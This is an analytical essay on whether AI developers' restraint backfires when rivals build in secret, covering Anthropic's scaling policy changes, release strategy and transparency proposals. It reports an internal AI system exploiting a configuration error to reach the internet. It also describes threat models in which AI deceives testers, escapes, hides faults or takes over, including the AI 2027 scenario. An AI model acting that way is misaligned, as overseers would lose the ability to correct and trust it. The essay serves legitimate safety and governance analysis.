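# Does secret, unregulated AI research make public safety research and restraint counterproductive?

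## What the argument claims

Restraint in AI development is a developer's choice not to train, use, release or publish something that it could. Developers usually give safety as the reason. Critics object that restraint can backfire because, while careful developers hold back, less careful ones build powerful systems in private, leaving the rest of society unprepared for them. In this debate, a careful developer is one that accepts slower progress or less revenue to reduce risk. The term is relative, and companies often apply it to themselves.

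On 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it now holds models back when it needs more time, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as one of them (Infobae, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes*, 2026). At the time, many employees at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). If another developer is secretly training an equally capable model, OpenAI's decision does not stop that developer and may put it ahead. The public, which has used neither model, then finds out what such a model can do only when something goes wrong.

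That story runs several claims together, and each can be true or false without the others.

### Displacement, concealment and familiarity

The displacement claim is that one developer's restraint passes the lead to a less careful developer, and that this matters. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which goes on to dispute the idea, summarises a version from the writer Scott Alexander, in which criticism of AI companies will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful of them, and "the reckless ones will get there first". The same argument can be made about countries. If campaigners slowed AI mainly in the United States, developers elsewhere would continue and decide how things turn out.

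The displacement claim holds only if a rival is close enough behind to take the lead, keeps going when the leading developer stops, and is less careful than that developer. Being ahead must also give a developer some real influence over the outcome, because otherwise a change of leader would do little harm to safety.

The concealment claim is that restraint hides from the public what AI can do. It applies most clearly when a company keeps using and improving a system that it withholds from the public. The internal-public gap is the difference, measured in months or ability, between a developer's best internal system and the best system the public can use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on release policy, gives the example of Claude Mythos. Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released the model to the public four months later.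 Concealment can be partial, since outsiders could read about Mythos during that time but only chosen partners could try it.

The familiarity claim is that a society copes better with an escaped AI system if it has already seen similar abilities. An escaped system is one that acts outside the limits its operators set, on computers they do not control. For example, hospitals and software firms that have spent a year defending themselves against AI that finds security flaws may do better when such an AI escapes. One can accept this claim without holding any view on restraint.

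Displacement would count against restraint even if the public saw every new system immediately. The concealment part of the objection also needs the familiarity claim, because hiding an ability leaves people less able to deal with an escaped system only if seeing that ability would have helped them. Displacement and concealment can also conflict, since a reckless rival that takes the lead and sells its system to everybody is no longer concealing it. The scenario that combines them, in which the rival's system catches society unprepared, requires a rival that gets ahead and keeps its system secret.

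### From training to release

The word "restraint" covers decisions at several stages in the life of an AI model. A modern model is a very large network of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

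Anyone with a copy of a model's finished weights and enough computers can run the model, which is why companies guard the weights and thieves might want them. Some developers publish their weights, and anybody can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than they could on the developer's own service.

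The first users of a trained model are normally the people who made it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". A company might use such a system to write its software or to help design the next model. Public release means the general public can use the system, usually over the internet while the weights stay on the company's machines. A limited release gives access only to selected partners. "Frontier" systems are the most capable that exist at a given time, released or not, so they can be more capable than any the public has used.

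### Four ways of holding back

A developer can decline to train models. For example, Infobae reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

A company can also restrict its internal use of a model or decline to use it at all. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. The company paused the internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

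Declining to release a model is the kind of restraint outsiders notice most, but it doesn't limit training or internal use. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that when models are close to automating AI research, companies should release them to the public before using them for their own research.

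Finally, a developer can decline to publish what it has learned. Grace mentions a precedent from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. In the scheme she outlines, a journal checks a result, announces that it exists without giving details, and records who found it first. Much depends on what the developer withholds. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do and scientists should be able to study them, but terrorists should not be able to get the weights. Under this proposal, a company would publish its test results but not its weights.

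The three claims bear on these choices unequally.

| Kind of restraint | Displacement | Concealment | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training | Directly: a rival may train the system instead | Hardly: the developer has no such system to hide | Only if somebody else builds the system |
| Not using internally | Directly: the developer gives up AI help with its own research | Only if the developer also keeps quiet about the model | Only if the public cannot use the model either |
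| Not releasing | In part: the developer loses customers and revenue but may keep its technical lead | Directly | Directly |
| Not publishing | In reverse, where the withheld material would have helped rivals | Where the developer withholds what a system can do | Weakly: people read less about an ability they could not try anyway |

Believing that delayed release leaves the public unprepared is not, by itself, a reason to oppose a pause in training. Someone who fears displacement may strongly oppose such a pause but welcome a company's decision to keep its methods secret.

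### Who the secret developer might be

Secret development means building or using AI whose existence or abilities are unknown to the public and regulators. The developer itself may be famous.

The public may know that a company exists and roughly what it is trying to build, but not how far it has got. The AI Futures Project describes how this might look with AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Knowledge of what the newest systems could do would be limited to a few teams in a closed part of the company, its leadership, its security staff and some people in the executive branch of the US government. The company would have reasons to stay silent, because disclosure could provoke a public backlash, push competitors to race harder or lead someone to shut the project down. Stix and colleagues add a commercial motive. A company whose AI can do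 the work of its own researchers may gain more by keeping that AI to itself than by selling access, since selling access also lets competitors use it.

A state AI programme is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, so any claim that a programme is secret should specify from whom. There is also no sharp line between state programmes and companies because, as Stix and colleagues note, companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control.

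An unknown group is a developer that outsiders do not know exists. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which would seem to exclude most such groups. The same report describes two developments that lower this barrier. Developers can now spread training across many separate computers or data centres, and they can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating a stronger one's outputs. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it cannot by itself produce models more capable than the best existing ones.

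These differences affect how much displacement restraint causes. When a careful company holds back, its customers, investors and staff may move to a competing company, which then speeds up. A state programme does not depend on customers. An unknown group may proceed at the same pace whatever the careful company does, in which case restraint does not help the group, except perhaps by letting it finish first.

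### Worse than what?

A critic who calls restraint counterproductive is claiming that it leads to a worse result than some alternative, and has to say which one. One alternative is for a developer to keep training, using and releasing systems at its current pace. Another is to release each system to the public sooner after building it. A third is for competing companies or countries to slow down together.

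The same act of restraint can look good against one of these alternatives and bad against another. If a company stops training for a year on its own and loses its lead, a joint pause might well have been better. That doesn't mean the company should have carried on, because carrying on might have been worse than either. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment, which leaves a choice between releasing earlier and slowing every stage. The AI Futures Project holds that a serious slowdown would need international coordination. Infobae reports that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

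Restraint can also fail without being counterproductive. Grace lists futility as a separate objection, that slowing AI down might only postpone the disaster by a few years. Suppose a secret rival will finish a dangerous system on the same day whatever a careful developer does. The careful developer then gives something up by holding back but does not bring the danger any closer. To show that restraint makes matters worse, a critic must also argue that the careful developer's own system, or the public's experience with it, would have done some good by that day.

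The comparison must also specify a harm and a period of time. A delayed release could deprive criminals of a useful tool this year and leave the public less ready for a much stronger system three years later. People who agree on both effects may still disagree about the delay because they weigh the effects differently.

### Safety research without restraint

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, to detect when they do not, and to limit the damage. Much of it requires no restraint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives an example involving open-weight models, which users can retrain for harmful purposes. Researchers removed text about biological hazards from the pre-training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through retraining as models given standard safety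 measures after pre-training. A developer that adopts this method can still train its model, use it, and release its weights publicly.

Safety research can lead to restraint. For example, a test may reveal a dangerous ability, and the developer may delay release as a result. But the test and the delay are separate decisions, because the developer could instead have fixed the fault and released on schedule, or ignored the finding. Even if the delay turned out to be a mistake, it would not follow that running the test was a mistake too.

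An argument against safety research therefore needs its own premises. A critic might say that outside researchers cannot examine secret systems and so work on problems that the most advanced projects have already moved past. This would make their research less useful, but it would not show that the research is harmful. To show that, the critic would have to establish that the published findings speed up dangerous projects more than they help make AI safe, or that the research draws people and money away from something better.

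## The case that restraint hands the lead to less careful developers

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to hold back whatever other companies did, and it cites the displacement argument as its reason. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

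Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version on 24 February. The company now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do separately from those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Once AI can do that, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its important development work and regularly test its models' behaviour.

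In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others kept training and releasing systems without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers "would lose their ability to do safety research", and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

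Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that it was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that judged protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Under the old policy, a company in that position might have had to stop for years.

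### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out when Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release. The commitment applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

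If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay until its safeguards are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a convincing safety case.

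Neither commitment covers the case that worries Anthropic, where several developers are close together and some are careless. Secret development makes that case harder to rule out. If some developers hide what they are building, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model, and it cannot have strong evidence about a hidden developer's safeguards. As its suspicion of secret rivals grows, the commitments therefore require it to delay less often.

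Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as it clarified in April in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). If it goes ahead despite high industry-wide risk, partly because other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must publicly describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

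These rules became less hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated-research threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

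Meeting the threshold does not by itself commit Anthropic to a delay, because the company would also need the evidence about its competitors. The policy may change again. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) relays a TechCrunch report that the company is considering an update to keep humans in control of frontier development.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, defends the change more strongly than the company does, though he speaks only for himself. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and says he never meant them to make careful companies slow down alone. He wanted them to push companies toward better safeguards and to give regulators practices already tried elsewhere.

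Karnofsky thinks the old promise distorted how Anthropic assessed its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt it badly and, he thought, done the public little good. Staff were therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. This part of his case would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors, because any company that must stop when it finds a danger has an incentive to avoid finding one.

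The rest of Karnofsky's case does concern competitors. He expects that a company that paused alone, which some people hope could raise the alarm, would look deluded in the current political climate, with evidence too weak to convince most people, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company calling for everyone to stop is more credible when it is in the lead.

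He thinks future circumstances could justify a unilateral pause, but he doubts that anybody can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to promise one. Someone could therefore accept most of his defence and still think Anthropic should pause in a particular case.

### The argument as a calculation

A simple calculation makes it easier to see what the displacement argument assumes. All the numbers in it are invented.

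Suppose that a careful developer and a careless one are competing to build the first system capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the risk depends only on who gets there first. If the careful developer leads, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If the careless one leads, it is 20%. While both continue at full speed, each has a 50% chance of leading, so the total risk is:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

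Now suppose the careful developer pauses training, and its chance of leading falls to 20%. If the pause changes nothing else, the total risk is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

The pause has added three percentage points of risk, because the more dangerous developer is now more likely to lead.

But a pause is meant to make AI safer. If the delay cuts both developers' risks by a fraction *r*, the total becomes 18% × (1 − *r*), which is lower than 15% when *r* is greater than one sixth. For example, cutting the two risks by a fifth, to 8% and 16%, would bring the total down to 14.4%, and holding back would be the better choice.

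The break-even point moves a great deal with the inputs. In each row below, one input differs from the original example.

| Changed input | Total risk if the careful developer continues | Total risk if it pauses, before any safety gain | Cut in both risks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| The pause lowers its chance of leading only to 45% | 15% | 15.5% | 3% |
| The careless developer's risk is 12% | 11% | 11.6% | 5% |
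| The careless developer's risk is 40% | 25% | 34% | 26% |
| The careless developer's risk rises from 20% to 22% during the pause | 15% | 19.6% | 23% |

The last row represents Anthropic's point about safety research. If a careful company that falls behind can no longer develop safety methods for others to copy, its rival's system may become more dangerous. The pause then has to achieve more to be worthwhile.

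The effect of a pause also depends on whose system it makes safer. In the original example, suppose the careful developer uses the pause to make its own system perfectly safe but the careless one learns nothing. The total risk is then 16%, still more than the 15% from continuing. A pause that gives up so much of the lead can reduce total risk only if some of the safety gain reaches the rival, perhaps because the careful developer publishes its methods or governments use the time to set rules. A pause is easier to justify when it gives up less of the lead. If the careful developer's chance of leading falls only to 45%, reducing its own risk from 10% to about 8.9% is enough to keep the total at 15%.

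The risk that a pause adds depends on how much of its lead the developer loses and how much more dangerous the rival is. Past releases offer some evidence of how quickly rivals catch up. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a company's chance of causing a catastrophe, so the 10% and 20% figures and the gap between them are guesses. Any estimate of the delay's benefit is a forecast about research that nobody has done yet.

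The leader may also not be the only developer that matters. Anthropic itself writes that the overall risk depends on the actions of multiple developers. If both developers finish their systems, and each system can independently cause a catastrophe with the same risks as before (10% for the careful developer's and 20% for its rival's), the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. If the careful developer never builds its system, the risk is 20%. In this case, holding back reduces the danger unless the careful developer's participation would have cut the risk from its rival's system from 20% to about 11% or less.

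In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that other companies can adopt the safety methods his company publishes, and that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI built carelessly. Whether these benefits of participation outweigh the risk from an additional frontier system is a separate question from who would take the lead.

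### Self-interest and the choice of numbers

By this argument, an AI company can best protect the world by continuing to do what earns it money. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now also has public shareholders who benefit when it keeps up with its competitors.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, challenged Amodei about the company's conduct, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its abandoned promise to slow down or stop, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with decisions that had required sacrifices from Anthropic, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced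 the company's decision in several cases.

Anthropic has something to gain from this argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic also estimates how dangerous its own models are, how dangerous its rivals' models are and how much a delay would achieve, and a small change in any of these estimates can reverse the answer. Requiring approval from the board and the Trust provides some protection, but both are part of the company's own governance.

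Independent reviewers can do more. METR had access to Anthropic's private risk report and, according to Zinner, thought the public version understated how much AI research was accelerating. But Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of the relevant material, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers move faster. A developer can therefore cite the fear of helping rivals both as a reason to continue and as a reason to keep outsiders from checking whether continuing is justified.

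### If every developer thinks it is the careful one

Two companies can each believe they are the careful developer in the calculation. Both then continue, and each takes the other's refusal to stop as proof that stopping would be dangerous. If each would in fact create a 15% risk by leading, the risk is 15% whichever company leads. A pause by either company then adds no risk, and any safety gain from it is worth having.

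The same can happen between countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Officials in those states may also believe they must not let American companies build it first.

Developers differ, and a company can offer evidence that it is more careful, such as outside reviews or a record of giving up advantages for the sake of safety. Anthropic's commitment to match competitors that have strong safeguards is meant to stop mutual suspicion from pushing every developer to keep advancing. It helps only if each competitor can show that its safeguards are strong, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments apply.

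People also disagree about whether a careful developer needs to lead. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on other companies copying Anthropic's safety practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account and concerns visible practices that attract staff, so it is weaker evidence that companies would copy expensive safeguards that outsiders wouldn't notice.

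Amodei admits that leading the industry also speeds it up, and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses these admissions against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build more powerful AI itself. Since Anthropic could set an example from second place, he doubts that the extra influence it gains by leading justifies speeding up the race.

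The calculation can include his objection. If the careful developer's participation in the race makes developers cut corners enough to raise both risks by a fifth, to 12% and 24%, continuing gives a total risk of 18%, the same as pausing.

### The cost of dropping a promise

A company that abandons a promise because it has become too burdensome gives others less reason to trust its next one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, raises a related worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

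Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, so he thinks companies lose little by admitting that they wouldn't. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, though he accepts that the company gave the impression of a firmer promise. He also argues that changing the policy early, with an explanation, sends a better signal than abandoning it at the last moment.

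It is debatable how early Anthropic dropped the promise. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance at the time of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, the company announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. The old and new thresholds are not identical, so the old policy would not necessarily have forced a pause in November, but Anthropic may have dropped the promise shortly before it would have had to keep it.

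Anthropic now sets public goals it calls ambitious but achievable, and it has met some of them. One was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as its paid outside testers combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a company can take goals seriously without threatening to stop work if it misses them. However, Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach while continuing to develop AI, so meeting them doesn't show what it would do if safety and speed seriously conflicted.

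Anthropic has since held back even though no promise required it to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Such brief restraint is consistent with the displacement argument, since a delay of a few weeks may give up little of the lead. Because Anthropic chose these delays itself, it can also end them whenever it thinks a competitor is getting too close.

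## The case that delaying release leaves society unprepared

A company can stay at the front of AI development while showing outsiders very little of what it has built. The displacement argument gives such a company a reason to keep training, but little guidance on when to release the results to the public. Critics of delayed release argue that people outside the company cannot easily prepare for abilities they have never seen.

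### OpenAI's reasons for gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", years before critics used this argument against AI companies. It said that releasing successively stronger systems would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation. OpenAI would also learn from its mistakes with weaker systems, and so avoid having only one chance to get a powerful one right.

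This reasoning depends on how AI progresses. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI contrasts two possibilities. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, developers can learn little about it from today's systems, and the best they can do is practise by treating weak systems with more caution than seems necessary. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld. If each system is only somewhat better than the last, using the current one is the best way to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now takes this second view and calls its policy "iterative deployment".

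Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already following the philosophy it now presents as new when it released GPT-2 gradually, starting with a smaller version. If he is right, a company can temporarily hold back its strongest model and still let the public adjust in steps.

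If a company improves its model ten times but releases only the first and tenth versions, the public sees a sudden jump even though progress inside the company was steady. The policy therefore works only while public systems stay fairly close to internal ones.

OpenAI has said it might limit some releases. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms of release could shift, for instance if releases helped malicious users or accelerated an unsafe race. In 2025 it wrote that it might then, for example, give access only to trusted users or release tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

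### An AI that builds its successor

*Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in mid-2026 on a secondary blog of the AI Futures Project. Its author is mainly worried about an AI takeover, either by a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, or by an AI serving a small group of people. The author reduces the route to a takeover to two steps:

1. A company uses an AI internally, where it can do AI research on its own. The AI helps build a more capable successor.
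2. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. If not, the company uses it internally and the process starts again.

The author thinks safety tests at release would come too late. Although the takeover happens in the second step, the AI that does the research in the first step determines what its successor wants. The group's scenario *AI 2027* illustrates this. In late 2027 a system named Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned superintelligence, Agent-5, and by December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, years after the last good opportunity to intervene.

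The company could in theory keep a dangerous successor locked up forever, but the author doubts it would succeed. The successor might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it. Competition and the successor's usefulness would push the company to release it. It might also escape, or somebody might steal its weights.

People who don't expect a takeover can reach a similar conclusion about tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. Many AI companies' safety policies also scheduled testing before release, which does little about harm a model causes while only the company is using it.

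These arguments show that delaying release may do little good, but not that it does harm. To argue that it does harm, the author claims that public use of the latest systems would help society steer the first step. Wider access would spread power among more people, let outside safety researchers study and use better models, and provide tools for coordination. It would also show people how fast AI was improving. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the acceleration, while the public uses models that are months old, and this contributes to the failure to act. The scenario comes from the same group as the essay, so it illustrates the claim but isn't independent evidence for it.

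The two claims lead the author to advise delaying release only if the earlier stages slow down too. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every four months. If it delays each release by an extra four months but changes nothing else, the public falls one more generation behind. If it also stops development and internal use for those four months, the gap does not grow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests almost the opposite schedule. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many settings of his models, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. If the two-step account is correct, the pause helps only if the company also stops using the new system to build the next one.

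### Who gets access during a delay

Delaying release helps society prepare only if somebody uses the time. The adaptation buffer is the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Anthropic tried to use that period with Claude Mythos. *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, the company published a 244-page report on the model, which it did not plan to release to the public, and launched Project Glasswing to give selected technology partners access. The aim was to let defenders prepare before less responsible developers had models with the same abilities.

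*Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one. That seems too pessimistic for software security. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, which also protect users without access to the model. OpenAI also disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux, with proposed patches.

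The guess is more plausible for public understanding, because a teacher or a member of parliament learns little about an AI from a patch to their browser. Limited release also gives somebody the power to choose who benefits, which is part of the danger for people who fear that a small group will control powerful AI. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

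### The costs of releasing sooner

The author concedes that earlier release could help people misuse AI. The author thinks delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is likely to make things worse after that. Public use helps society discover what a model can do and lets more defenders prepare. The trade-off also depends on the threat. Defenders probably have a harder time against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests with little loss to defenders.

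A company could instead keep its public models permanently well behind its internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. The author takes this strategy seriously as a response to misuse alone, but thinks it would be expensive and require discipline. If the company later abandoned the strategy and released a much stronger model, society might be worse prepared than if public models had improved steadily.

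The author writes that faster AI research elsewhere is "plausibly the biggest downside" of early release. Rivals could use a released model to automate their own research, or train on its outputs. Powerful AI would then arrive sooner, and the leader's advantage would shrink. Early release therefore conflicts with the displacement argument, since a careful developer that releases its best model may be helping a careless one catch up. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this downside but doesn't estimate either. Developers might reduce the problem by blocking the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

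Delaying release may be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. The author thinks this is very possible and asks people who support delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. This matters for policy because a rule that only slows releases may be the easiest to pass first.

The author suspects, with little confidence, that several existing laws may do more harm than good. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report, including a catastrophic risk assessment, before releasing a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements, and the EU's AI Act imposes evaluations and other duties on models sold there that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The author also worries about proposals to make developers pay for substantial harm, because internal use rarely harms outsiders directly, so the cost would fall mostly on releases.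 However, people learn something about a model from a required report, even though the requirement delays their chance to try it. If the report takes two weeks to write, the public may be better prepared as a result.

### Too few people checking

Daniel Kokotajlo worries more about what outsiders know than about whether they can use the product. In his April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project on training AGI in secret, he predicted that only a few dozen people would be assigned to work out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials would then decide which of those people's concerns to take seriously.

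Those leaders would face unusual questions. They might have to decide whom an AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Researchers might propose retraining a system so that people could follow its reasoning, which would be very expensive and might not work. Kokotajlo recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists could base their calculations on physical laws, but AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training.

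Kokotajlo distinguishes between faults that an AI tries to hide and faults that it does not. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single fault that it manages to hide could be catastrophic. He expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few such faults. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that insiders believe is safe, partly because they have strong motives to believe it. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic.

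Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared it would cause an intense race, won by somebody who cut corners on safety. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and that the Chinese government would probably learn of a secret project through spying, so secrecy would mostly keep the public uninformed. He also used to think that good people had to build AGI first to stop bad people from seizing power with it, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

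He therefore proposes a middle course in which companies would inform the public about their models without releasing the weights. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are safe enough, and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval.

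Kokotajlo expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The number of faults found would not rise in proportion, since many people would find the same ones. But when the only people looking are a few dozen who share an employer, even a modest number of independent reviewers could help. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions.

One commenter on the essay objected that published results and research access would speed up other American companies, which do not spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. This weakens Kokotajlo's claim that rivals will know anyway. Another noted that companies that guard their secrets well may also spend more on safety, in which case a disclosure rule would hurt the careful companies most. A defender of the proposal replied that investors and people in the industry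 mostly know what is happening already, while the public lacks credible sources and can dismiss it as hype.

This proposal does not require a public release. A company could satisfy most of Kokotajlo's demands while holding a model back for six months, if it published its test results and let researchers study the model.

OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Its work will include examining unreleased models to test whether training rewarded them for subverting their developers' intentions and whether anyone would detect such behaviour.

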